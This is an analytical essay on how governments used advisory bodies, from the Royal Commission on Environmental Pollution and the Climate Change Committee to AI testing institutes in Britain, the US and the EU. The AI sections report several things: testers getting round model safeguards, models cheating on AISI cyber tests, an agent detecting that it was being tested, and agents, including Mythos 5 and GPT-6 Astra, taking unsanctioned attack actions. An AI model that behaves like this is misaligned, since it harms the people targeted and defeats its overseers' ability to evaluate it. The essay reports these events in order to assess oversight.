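The commission's 1989 report on releasing genetically engineered organisms into the environment recommended that nobody do so without a licence. Britain had only rudimentary rules on such releases at the time. Parliament passed legal controls the next year, in the same Act that introduced integrated pollution control.

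The Department of the Environment's *Government response to the thirteenth report of the Royal Commission* (1993) appeared four years after the report and three years after the law, so the need to publish it cannot have made ministers act in 1990. Because the European Community also adopted a directive on such releases in 1990, Britain would have needed some controls even without the commission. The report's contribution was probably to the timing and design of the British system.

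Later advice on the subject had less effect. The commission followed up with Genhaz, a set of checks for finding possible hazards before anyone released a modified plant. In 1991 a minister called it a welcome contribution that officials were examining (Hansard's *Environmental hazards*). In February 1999 the commission asked for new arrangements to weigh wider considerations, and for a published explanation of every official decision on modified organisms. That May the government announced two new strategic commissions on biotechnology. The two bodies resemble the first request, but the commission had made that request in response to a review of the system that the government had already begun.

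### The 60 percent cut, 2000

In June 2000 the commission recommended that Britain plan to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 60 percent by 2050. It started from a limit of 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and assumed "contraction and convergence", a scheme under which global emissions would shrink while every country moved towards the same emissions per person. Britain's share implied the 60 percent cut.

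The government took 32 months to answer. In the meantime, Tony Blair had a Cabinet Office unit review energy policy, and the government consulted the public. The government published its answer, *U.K. Government Response to the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution's Twenty-Second Report* (2003), alongside an energy white paper, and agreed that Britain should put itself "on a path" to the 60 percent cut.

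Ministers were more cautious about the reasoning and the means. They called contraction and convergence one of several possible models for a global agreement. The commission wanted long-term targets for renewable energy well beyond 10 percent of electricity, and the government offered an "aspiration" to reach 20 percent. The commission also wanted to replace the climate change levy, a charge on business energy bills, with a carbon tax on all sectors, but the government kept the levy. The government accepted a figure for 2050, which would cause that government little difficulty, but was slower to accept policies that would raise bills before the next election.

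Even so, the government later wrote the commission's figure into a draft climate bill, as IPPR's *2050 Vision* records. The figure became the starting point for a stricter one, as IPPR argued that the science by then required at least 80 percent. Few advisory reports have influenced legislation so clearly. The Act that followed created the body that replaced the commission as the main source of climate advice.

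### Why the government abolished the commission

Official reviews in 2000 and 2007 found that the commission was still needed. In June 2008 the environment department promised to keep supporting it and identified savings of up to £89,000 a year (Defra 2008). Two years later a new coalition government announced that it would close the commission.

In the Defra statement of July 2010, the environment secretary, Caroline Spelman, said that few organisations could give advice on the environment in 1970 but many now could, including Foresight, the research councils and the Royal Society. She also wanted to cut public spending and the number of public bodies. On the same day, she withdrew her department's funding from the Sustainable Development Commission, which checked the government's record.

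Spelman was right that expertise had become common. But the bodies on her list mostly answered questions from government or funded research, and none had a standing right to choose an awkward subject and expect a public reply. Most of them already existed when the 2007 review found the commission useful. The wish for fewer public bodies therefore explains the timing of the closure better than any change in the need for advice. The commission was also easy to close because it rested on a royal warrant, so ministers did not have to ask Parliament to repeal a law.

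### How the Climate Change Act works

The Climate Change Act 2008 gave the newer committee a much more secure position. It set a legally binding target for 2050 and a series of carbon budgets, each of which caps the country's total greenhouse gas emissions over five years. LSE's *The role and influence of the UK's Committee on Climate Change* (2018) describes the committee's part in the system. The process has five steps:

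1. The committee recommends a limit, usually more than a decade before the five-year period begins.
2. Ministers propose a limit to Parliament. They can choose a different one, but must then publish their reasons.
3. Parliament votes on the limit. If both houses approve, it becomes law.
4. Each year the committee reports to Parliament on whether emissions are falling fast enough and what the government should do.
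5. The government must publish a reply to each of these progress reports.

The Climate Change Committee cannot fine a minister or block an airport. But once Parliament has approved a carbon budget, the government has a legal duty to meet it, and campaigners can go to court. The High Court ruled in 2022 and 2024 that the government's plans did not satisfy the Climate Change Act. The committee's advice on emissions limits can therefore become legally enforceable, but the government does not have to follow its advice on how to meet them.

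### Limits accepted, policies mostly not

The committee's first report proposed an 80 percent cut in emissions by 2050 and the first three carbon budgets, covering 2008 to 2022. Parliament has now approved seven budgets, all at or very close to the level the committee advised. *Hot Air*, a hostile account from the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, grants that governments have generally followed the committee on targets and budgets. But it argues that the advice was poor, and accuses the committee of withholding the calculations behind its costs for net zero, the later and stricter target for 2050. If that criticism is right, the committee's influence on ministers is a weakness of the system, because few people in government were checking its calculations.

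Its record on delivery is very different. For *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (2026), Dudley, Holmes and colleagues matched the recommendations in the committee's annual reports from 2009 to 2020 with the government's written replies. They classed each reply as an acceptance, a rejection or non-committal. The committee had made at least 700 recommendations and the government had answered 592, so the duty to respond still left more than 100 without an answer. CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing on the study, gives the results:

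| Government's reply | Cutting emissions (484 recommendations) | Adapting to climate change (108 recommendations) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 22% | 27% |
| Non-committal | 31% | 24% |
| Rejected | 47% | 49% |

Overall, the government accepted 23 percent of the recommendations, hardly any of them in full. CAST says that 2 percent of the accepted recommendations, or about three, were accepted in full. The Tyndall Centre's *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies* appears to give the figure as 2 percent of all recommendations, which would be about 12.

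The researchers also tested which features of a recommendation were associated with acceptance. Advice on cutting emissions was over four times more likely to be accepted if it covered several sectors of the economy, and less likely if it concerned buildings and included a target or a deadline. The government more often rejected advice addressed to a department with no legal responsibility for climate change. Recommendations on adaptation were nearly five times more likely to be accepted if they were repeated.

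CAST concludes that advisers should be tenacious, and they probably should. But the committee may have repeated the recommendations it thought ministers were close to accepting, which would make repetition look more effective than it was. The finding about targets is less encouraging. Advisers could raise their score by asking for less, because a recommendation without a number or a date is easier to accept, but it is also easier to forget.

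Written acceptance is an imperfect measure, because a government can accept a recommendation and do nothing, or reject one and adopt it under another name three years later. Ministers also count generously. In October 2023 the government said it was "partly or fully acting" on 85 percent of the committee's priority recommendations, according to edie's *Government rubbishes CCC's recommendations on airport expansions and fossil fuels*. That June the committee had found credible plans for only a quarter of the emissions cuts that the law required. The two figures measure different things, but that doesn't fully explain such a wide gap. Without the duty to reply, the government might never have published a figure for others to dispute.

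### What members of Parliament did with the advice

Even if the government accepts few of its recommendations, the committee could still have influence through Parliament, because opposition members can use its progress reports against the government. Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021) examined this in *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* by collecting every mention of the committee in parliamentary proceedings from 2008 to 2018.

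They found that all the major parties used the committee's analysis and that its influence grew over the decade. Members cited it in debates on carbon budgets, where the Act gives it a formal role, and also in debates on energy policy and spending on flood defences. Most politicians who mentioned the committee supported it, and they used its work to hold the government to account and argue for more ambitious policy. The researchers found little evidence that ministers used it merely to justify decisions they had already made. They describe the committee as mainly a "knowledge broker", a trusted supplier of information, and at times a "policy entrepreneur", a body that pushes for particular policies.

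Counting every mention is more systematic than asking members what they read, and citations from all parties suggest that members saw the committee as fair. But those who cited it to demand more ambitious policy may well have wanted that policy already. That would be strategic use by the opposition, even if the government seldom used the committee that way. Fankhauser had also been one of the committee's original members.

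During the study period, 2008 to 2018, the leaders of all the main parties supported the Act, so quoting the committee carried little political risk. The study cannot show whether members of a party that wants to repeal the Act would still treat the committee as neutral.

### The end of the agreement between the parties

Only a handful of MPs voted against the Climate Change Act in 2008. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if her party won a majority at the next election. Ward (2025) disputed her reasons in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) describes how Nigel Farage's party, Reform UK, has also become a major force while campaigning against net zero policies.

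The Seventh Carbon Budget was the first real test since the split. In February 2025 the committee advised cutting emissions to 87 percent below 1990 levels by 2040 (Carbon Brief, *Reducing emissions 87% by 2040 would help 'cut household costs by £1,400'*, 2025). The government proposed the same figure. The House of Commons passed it comfortably on 24 June 2026, with Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens in support and the Conservatives and Reform opposed (Holder, *'A decisive moment'*, 2026).

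The Climate Change Committee's annual progress report came out on the day of the vote. It found that the government was not cutting emissions fast enough and needed a more ambitious plan to replace fossil fuels with electricity. The committee's chief executive, Emma Pinchbeck, could raise this with members of Parliament in September at the Environmental Audit Committee's session *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026). Likely topics included a possible weakening of the targets for electric car sales.

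By late October, campaigners were warning that several pending decisions could together breach the carbon budgets. BusinessGreen's *'Climate climbdown'* (2026) lists decisions on the Rosebank oil field, electric car targets, Heathrow airport and heat pump funding. The government had approved the committee's limit for 2040 four months earlier and was now considering measures that would make it harder to meet.

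### Did the duty to respond make the difference?

Supporters of the British model credit its legal design. Averchenkova and colleagues (2018) argue in *The role of independent bodies in climate governance* that an effective advisory body needs a clear mandate in law and enough power to hold the government to account. Denmark offers some support for this, though one country is thin evidence. ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses* cites research suggesting that the Danish climate council had little influence because politicians relied on agreements between parties instead of a British-style law.

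A sceptic would answer that the British parties agreed on the aim in 2008 and would have set similar limits without a committee. In 2003 the government had already adopted an ambitious target, the 60 percent goal, on the advice of a body to which it had no legal duty to reply. No government has departed much from the committee's limits, so none has yet had to defend a large departure in public.

The figures on delivery are evidence against both explanations. From 2009 to 2020 the committee had a legal right to a reply and the support of every main party, yet the government accepted fewer than a quarter of its recommendations. Neither the duty nor the agreement was enough when advice meant higher costs or unpopular rules within a few years. The advice on limits was a single number for a distant period, and a minister who changed it would have had to publish reasons and win a vote. The duty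 to explain probably made the committee's number the default, but advice on limits was also the easiest to accept.

The 2026 vote shows that the default can outlast the agreement between parties as long as a majority still wants the policy, but not that the duty could restrain a government that rejects the aim. The Conservatives plan to repeal the Act, which they would have less reason to do if ministers could comfortably ignore the committee. However, the party is probably more worried about the courts' power to enforce the budgets than about the published replies.

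Repeal would need a majority in Parliament and a public debate, whereas Spelman could end the Royal Commission with a written statement. That gives the committee some protection between elections, but would give it very little if a party that had promised repeal won one.

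## The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the UK government. Its researchers test advanced AI models, often before their developers release them, and advise ministers on the risks. This means they produce their own data, while British science advisers during the pandemic depended on data other people had collected. AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model or to block a release.

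### From taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak's government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million, and soon appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair it. That November, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and ministers turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. They wrote in its founding paper that it would not be a regulator. Several leading AI companies agreed at the summit that governments should test their models before release, but the agreement was not legally binding.

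AISI reported that it had taken on 23 researchers by February 2024 and had a technical team of more than 30 by May. In 2025 it had over 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. The American Office of Technology Assessment never had a budget that large, even adjusted for inflation.

In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security". He said it would concentrate on serious threats such as cyberattacks, crime and the use of AI to make weapons, and would not focus on freedom of speech. Critics saw this as a retreat from studying the social harms of AI. The research changed less than the new name suggested. Over the next 18 months the institute still published studies of whether chatbots misinform voters, how they persuade people, and why they flatter users.

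The renaming also showed how easily ministers can alter the institute. AISI describes itself as a directorate of the science department, so it has no statute of its own. A minister could close it without asking Parliament, as ministers did with the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution.

In the second half of 2026 the institute moved closer to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reports that the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet has an AI Taskforce under Ollie Ilott, who had earlier run the institute. In September the institute's former chief technology officer became both its vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). These contacts at the top of government could disappear as quickly as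 those of the American office, which had worked for committee chairs who lost their posts in one election.

### How testing before release works

The developer decides whether to give the institute a model for pre-deployment testing, which version to provide, and for how long. The testers may get a nearly finished version shortly before launch. Sometimes the developer also switches off the safeguards (the filters and trained refusals that stop the public from using a model for harm) so that the testers can see what the model can do without them.

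The institute tests whether models have dangerous abilities, for example in hacking, chemistry or biology, and how well their safeguards resist someone determined to get round them. It also studies how models behave when nobody has asked them to do anything harmful, including whether they would sabotage safety research.

The developer and officials see the results, and the developer can act on them before release. The public usually sees less, because a full account could reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. The institute and its American counterpart published joint evaluations of an Anthropic model in November 2024 and an OpenAI model that December. Other findings appear only as a few sentences in a system card, the document in which a company describes a new model's abilities and risks.

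The institute doesn't need permission to test open-weight models, because their developers publish the files needed to run them. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

The institute's test scores are less exact than they appear. It found in 2026 that models scored higher when testers let them use more computing power, and that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability tests. In another experiment, an AI agent worked out which organisation was testing it, despite the testers' precautions, and a model that can tell it is being tested might behave differently when it isn't.

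The testing can also do harm. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It tightened its security and in October published an investigation of why one of the agents, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had behaved this way. The incident was embarrassing for a body whose authority depends on its technical skill, although the institute deserves some credit for disclosing it.

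### What developers changed

The clearest evidence that the institute's work is used directly concerns developers. OpenAI gave the institute non-public details of the protections against biological misuse in GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to the model's system card, the testers found several ways to get around its refusals, though a separate monitoring system flagged the answers. One method got past every layer, and OpenAI wrote that it was fixing the problem. In September, the company said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses and that some had led to engineering changes.

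Anthropic gave a similar account that September. The British and American testers had found a general way past the safeguards on its models, and the company redesigned part of the system instead of only blocking that method. The institute has since tested the internal monitors that some AI companies use to watch their own AI systems. These monitors are not part of any product the public can buy.

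Few of the advisory bodies described earlier have evidence this direct. The companies that received the advice name the institute, describe the flaws and say what they changed. Without the institute, the companies' own testers or other outsiders might have found the same flaws, but probably not all of them before release.

The evidence is still selective, because the companies write it. They use system cards partly to present themselves as careful developers, and they have little reason to record findings they ignored. They also had good reason to accept the changes they made. Repairing a filter costs much less than cancelling a launch, and a company benefits from learning about a weakness before its customers do. The record does not show what a developer would do if the institute told it that a finished model was too dangerous to sell.

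### The April result on Claude Mythos Preview

The institute's 2026 tests of hacking ability are a harder case because they measured how dangerous the models were, which no patch could change. Its most demanding tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into without human help.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave the institute early access, according to *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The institute tested the model's cyber capabilities and could compare it with earlier models because it had used similar tests since 2023. It published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

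The testers first set short exercises in which a model has to find and exploit one weakness. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The testers then used The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16.

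The network was small and weakly defended, and nobody was watching for intruders. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack poorly protected systems once it had access to the network, but the institute could not say whether it would defeat good defences. Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment.

Neither limit lasted long. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones, and a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved both ranges by mid-May (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

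The institute also had to keep revising its estimate of how fast models were improving. It tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut the figure to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that the two spring models had since outpaced even that rate, though it was unclear whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

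### The December report on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

The institute had written in April that it needed tests with real defences. It spent five months building one, called Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on protecting their computers, reviewed the design. Zero Energy had stronger security than the earlier ranges and, unlike them, had no weakness planted for the models to find.

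The results came out on 1 December 2026 in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both models broke into the network in every run they completed:

| Published | Model | Range | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
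| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing, and its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (reported in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

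*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the long list of reasons for caution that the institute published. OpenAI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an attack. It was also smaller and simpler than most companies' networks, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than the testers intended.

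These limits are serious, and the configuration mistake is the most awkward because the test was meant to have no easy way in. But GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network and failed every time, so the comparison between models is more reliable than any claim about how a real company would fare.

### What the companies did about the cyber results

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview instead of releasing it to everyone, but this is not clear evidence of the institute's influence. The company would probably have made the same decision without the institute's test, because its own tests had also found the model unusually good at hacking. It announced the restriction along with the model, before the institute published anything, although the testers may have shared their results privately first.

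OpenAI's case is similar. Its safety framework has a "Critical" level for models that can break into well-defended systems without human help. In a statement on its preparations, OpenAI wrote that early evaluation results for the forthcoming Astra model were too strong to rule out this level, and said it had increased testing of its safeguards and security. It later rated the finished model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical and released it.

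The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model about a week later with a Critical rating. The December report supported that rating but was not the basis for it. The public learned the test results about two weeks after the launch. Testing that ends so close to a launch can reveal a faulty safeguard but leaves little time for larger changes.

The institute provided an outside check on what developers said about their own models. A company may exaggerate its model's dangerous capabilities to attract attention or play them down to protect sales. Governments and customers have more reason to believe a tester that isn't selling the model, so the check was useful even if the developer had already reached the same conclusion.

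### Guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre

The institute's findings have had their most traceable effect on government through the NCSC. In March 2026, the two bodies wrote jointly about how defenders could use advanced AI. After the April results, the institute directed organisations to the NCSC's advice on basics such as installing security updates. The NCSC then issued international warnings that the threat was changing fast, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

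In June the science department (DSIT) and the NCSC described in *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) how they were trying out advanced models for defending government systems. They cited the institute's evaluations as evidence that the models were improving quickly. They also wrote that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real ones, which was a reason to run their own trials. This is a small but fairly clear example of research shaping what officials did next.

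On the day of the Zero Energy report, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It told organisations to reassess their risks, take anything off the internet that did not need to be there, and install urgent updates within hours instead of days. The NCSC admitted that little of the advice was new, and cautioned that the results did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* gives the fullest account of the advice.

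Two parts of the guidance clearly depend on the institute's work. The NCSC warned that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. It also predicted that open-weight models would gain comparable abilities in 2027, based on the institute's estimate of how far they lag behind the leading closed models. A company could use that date to plan its security budget.

The prediction goes further than the institute's earlier research could support. In July the institute estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, but cautioned that this did not show whether open models would repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. That caveat is important for a forecast about still more capable models, and its omission is an example of what Weiss feared, that findings lose their qualifications as they spread.

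The NCSC would have warned about AI even without the institute. On 3 November its chief executive, Richard Horne, had already forecast an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that officials cited the surge in software flaws that technology companies were finding and fixing. The institute's tests probably made the December warning more urgent and more specific.

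The NCSC also cannot order most companies to follow its guidance. The institute's findings therefore passed from one advisory body to another, and their effect on security now depends on whether thousands of organisations decide to act.

### The letter to the prime minister

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), written on 29 November 2026, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned of a broader danger. AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and there was evidence that this was speeding up development. The directors said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. They also warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global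 action* (2026), nobody could reliably show that these methods would work on more powerful systems.

Burnham read parts of the letter aloud the next day to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of House of Commons committee chairs, and published it that afternoon. He called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, a principle set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He also wanted the G20 group of large economies to reach an agreement on AI in 2027.

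Few advisers get a prime minister to quote them in public within a day, but the speed is also a reason for caution. The letter was dated Sunday and the hearing was on Monday, so Downing Street may well have expected the letter and planned for Burnham to use it strategically.

Other people were pushing for the same things. Liam Byrne, a Labour committee chairman, published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) and claimed that many of the prime minister's principles came from his own committee's report on AI safety, released two weeks earlier. Byrne has an obvious interest in that claim, but the dates are consistent with it. Burnham also told the committee of evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the previous week, which would have alarmed any prime minister.

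The letter probably gave Burnham more authority to call the risk serious and more precise words to describe it. So far it has led to a statement of principle and a diplomatic aim. It will be easier to judge whether the letter influenced policy when Britain proposes specific terms for the G20 agreement.

### The bill that ministers promised

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, repeated the aim without naming a bill. In November 2024 Kyle said that legislation the next year would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into law and make the institute an independent body at arm's length from ministers.

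The bill did not come in 2025. British newspapers reported that ministers were reluctant to move out of step with the Trump administration or to discourage AI companies from investing in Britain. By that summer, ministers were talking about a broader bill that would also cover copyright and would take at least another year. In December 2026 the institute still lacked the powers that Kyle's plan implied. Taylor (2026) wrote in *The UK's AI Security Institute* in October that the institute was "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

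The institute published much more alarming findings in this period than it had when Labour wrote its manifesto, but evidence of risk was not enough to advance the bill. Ministers gave more weight to growth and relations with Washington. The British government has treated the institute much as it treated the Climate Change Committee, whose distant targets it accepted more readily than its costly measures. On AI, it has acted on guidance and principles but delayed rules that companies would dislike.

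The institute was never asked to campaign for the bill, and as part of a government department it could hardly criticise ministers in public for dropping one. An arm's-length body would have had more freedom to do so. One effect of the delay was that the institute did not have that freedom.

### Does voluntary access make the tester dependent?

Critics argue that the institute cannot be a proper check on companies that decide what it sees. A company can offer a model late, withhold a version or refuse access altogether. It can also stop cooperating if it dislikes what the testers publish, which gives the testers a reason to be lenient. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, argued in 2024 that voluntary agreements were not enough and that government needed legal powers over access to models and their release.

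The early record supports the critics. In April 2024, almost six months after the Bletchley Park summit, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not given the institute access to their models before release. Even Zero Energy has a gap that may matter, because all three models in the December report came from OpenAI. The institute wrote only that it expected to test other companies' models in future. A buyer or minister could not use the report to find out which company's model was the most dangerous.

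The institute and its supporters reply that companies share more with skilled people they trust than they would with an inspector. A law might oblige a company to hand over a model, but it would be less likely to produce informal help from the engineers who built it, early warning of the next model, or internal details like those OpenAI provided for GPT-5. On this view, if the institute could ban a product, it would soon deal mostly with the company's lawyers. Companies also want the institute's findings because they are useful.

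Later events partly support the reply. Anthropic and OpenAI both allowed testing before release by the end of 2024, Google DeepMind expanded its partnership in December 2025, and Microsoft agreed to work on testing in May 2026. The promise of a law may have encouraged Anthropic and OpenAI, since Kyle was then saying that testing would become compulsory. But the later agreements came after the bill had stalled, so fear of legislation cannot easily explain all of them.

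There is also some evidence about whether the institute softens its criticism of AI companies. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI had promoted GPT-6 Astra as better at "respecting task boundaries". On 28 September 2026 the institute published simulations in which that model carried out unauthorised attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Six weeks later OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6.2 Astra before launch, with the safeguards off. This is better evidence than the headlines about hacking ability, which a company might welcome as proof of its model's capability.

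One case can't show what happens when a finding threatens a launch worth billions of dollars. The system also depends on every important developer continuing to take part, and trust doesn't solve the problem that the developer with the most to hide is the most likely to refuse. A law could require all developers to provide a minimum level of access and still leave them free to offer more, as many regulated firms do. The concern that companies would become less candid is a stronger objection to letting testers block releases, because companies would then have a strong reason to hide the weaknesses testers were looking for.

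## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation beside the EU AI Office

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, like its UK counterpart, tests advanced AI models but has no power over the companies that build them. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a respected Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Companies mostly follow NIST's standards by choice, so the institute had no inspectors and could not fine anyone. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let its staff test major new models before and after release.

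In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. His statement, listed on the US Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page, called the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Testing continued under the new name. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Developers could therefore use the centre's findings directly, as they had used the UK institute's.

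The centre took a new name in autumn 2026, and its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, sets out its current mandate. It is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It must also compare American AI with foreign AI, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. That last task is hard to reconcile with neutral testing, because a finding that an American model is dangerous could help a foreign regulator justify new rules.

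No law establishes the centre or defines its duties. Its name has changed twice without a vote in Congress.

### Money and staff

Published comparisons with Britain differ because they count the American funding differently. Congress gives the centre $10 million a year. According to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, raised the centre's 2026 funding to about $15 million. On that basis, the UK institute has almost six times as much. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, counts only the $10 million and puts the centre's budget at about one-eighth of the British one.

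The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, is the third body worth comparing:

| | US centre | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | About £66 million (roughly $88 million) | Paid from the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's | Over 100 technical staff | More than 125 for all its work |
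| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | By legal demand |
| Power over release | None | None | Can have a model restricted or withdrawn |

The staff figure the Commission gave for the EU AI Office in 2025 makes the office look better equipped for testing than it is, because many of those people work on research funding, industrial policy or other parts of the law.

Several groups want a much larger American centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a budget of $67 million to $155 million a year, with secure computers on which staff could examine a model's internal files without risking theft. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has costed a plan at up to $84 million. Either budget would bring the centre close to the British level or above it. The centre has some very strong researchers,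 including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. But a small team can test only a few models well at a time, and losing a few people would hurt it badly.

### A director who lasted four days

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, became head of the centre. Anthropic had clashed with the administration, and the White House forced him out four days later. Officials had only then realised that he used to work for the company, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk.

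One can reasonably object to putting a company's former employee in charge of testing its models, but the government could have kept Burns out of decisions about Anthropic. The people who best understand these models have mostly worked at the few companies that build them. The White House also acted only after Burns had started, which suggests it was reacting to the company's name more than applying a conflict-of-interest rule. Chris Fall took over that month.

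In May the centre reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* called the government's plan a sharp reversal of its hands-off policy. The Commerce Department then removed the description of the agreements from its website without explanation. The agreements probably survived, because two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that it was still testing new models.

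In an executive order signed at the start of June, President Trump asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days with their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Companies could refuse. According to AskFuzz, an online outlet, the White House later completed the testing framework but did not publish it, and classified the thresholds at which a model would cause concern. Keeping some hacking tests secret is sensible, but outsiders who cannot see the thresholds cannot tell whether officials apply them equally to every company.

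In June the administration also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. The halt does not seem to have been complete, because NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, and the centre tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 with the UK institute in July. If these exceptions are typical, the government is publishing its assessments of Chinese models but not of the American models that most Americans use.

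### Who took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, a few days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the more advanced Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, is the main primary source for these events.

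The Commerce Department issued the order under its power to control exports, which it usually uses to restrict sales of sensitive goods and know-how to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known use of its kind. NIST and the export control bureau both belong to the department, so the government's testers and the officials who could stop a model both answered to Lutnick.

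Still, the tests did not prompt the order. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that a document from Amazon alarmed the administration. Amazon said it had found a way past the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks.

The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the administration said that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking ability of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that other companies' models could find the same flaws without any trick. It also said that the US government, the UK institute and others had spent thousands of hours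 in total attacking the safeguards before launch, and that none had found a universal way around them.

Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, so its word alone should not settle the matter. But CyberScoop also found that, by all accounts, the abilities Amazon described were not new. Anthropic says the administration gave it no written evidence. A published assessment from the centre would have been the obvious way to decide who was right, but the administration had just stopped the centre from publishing assessments.

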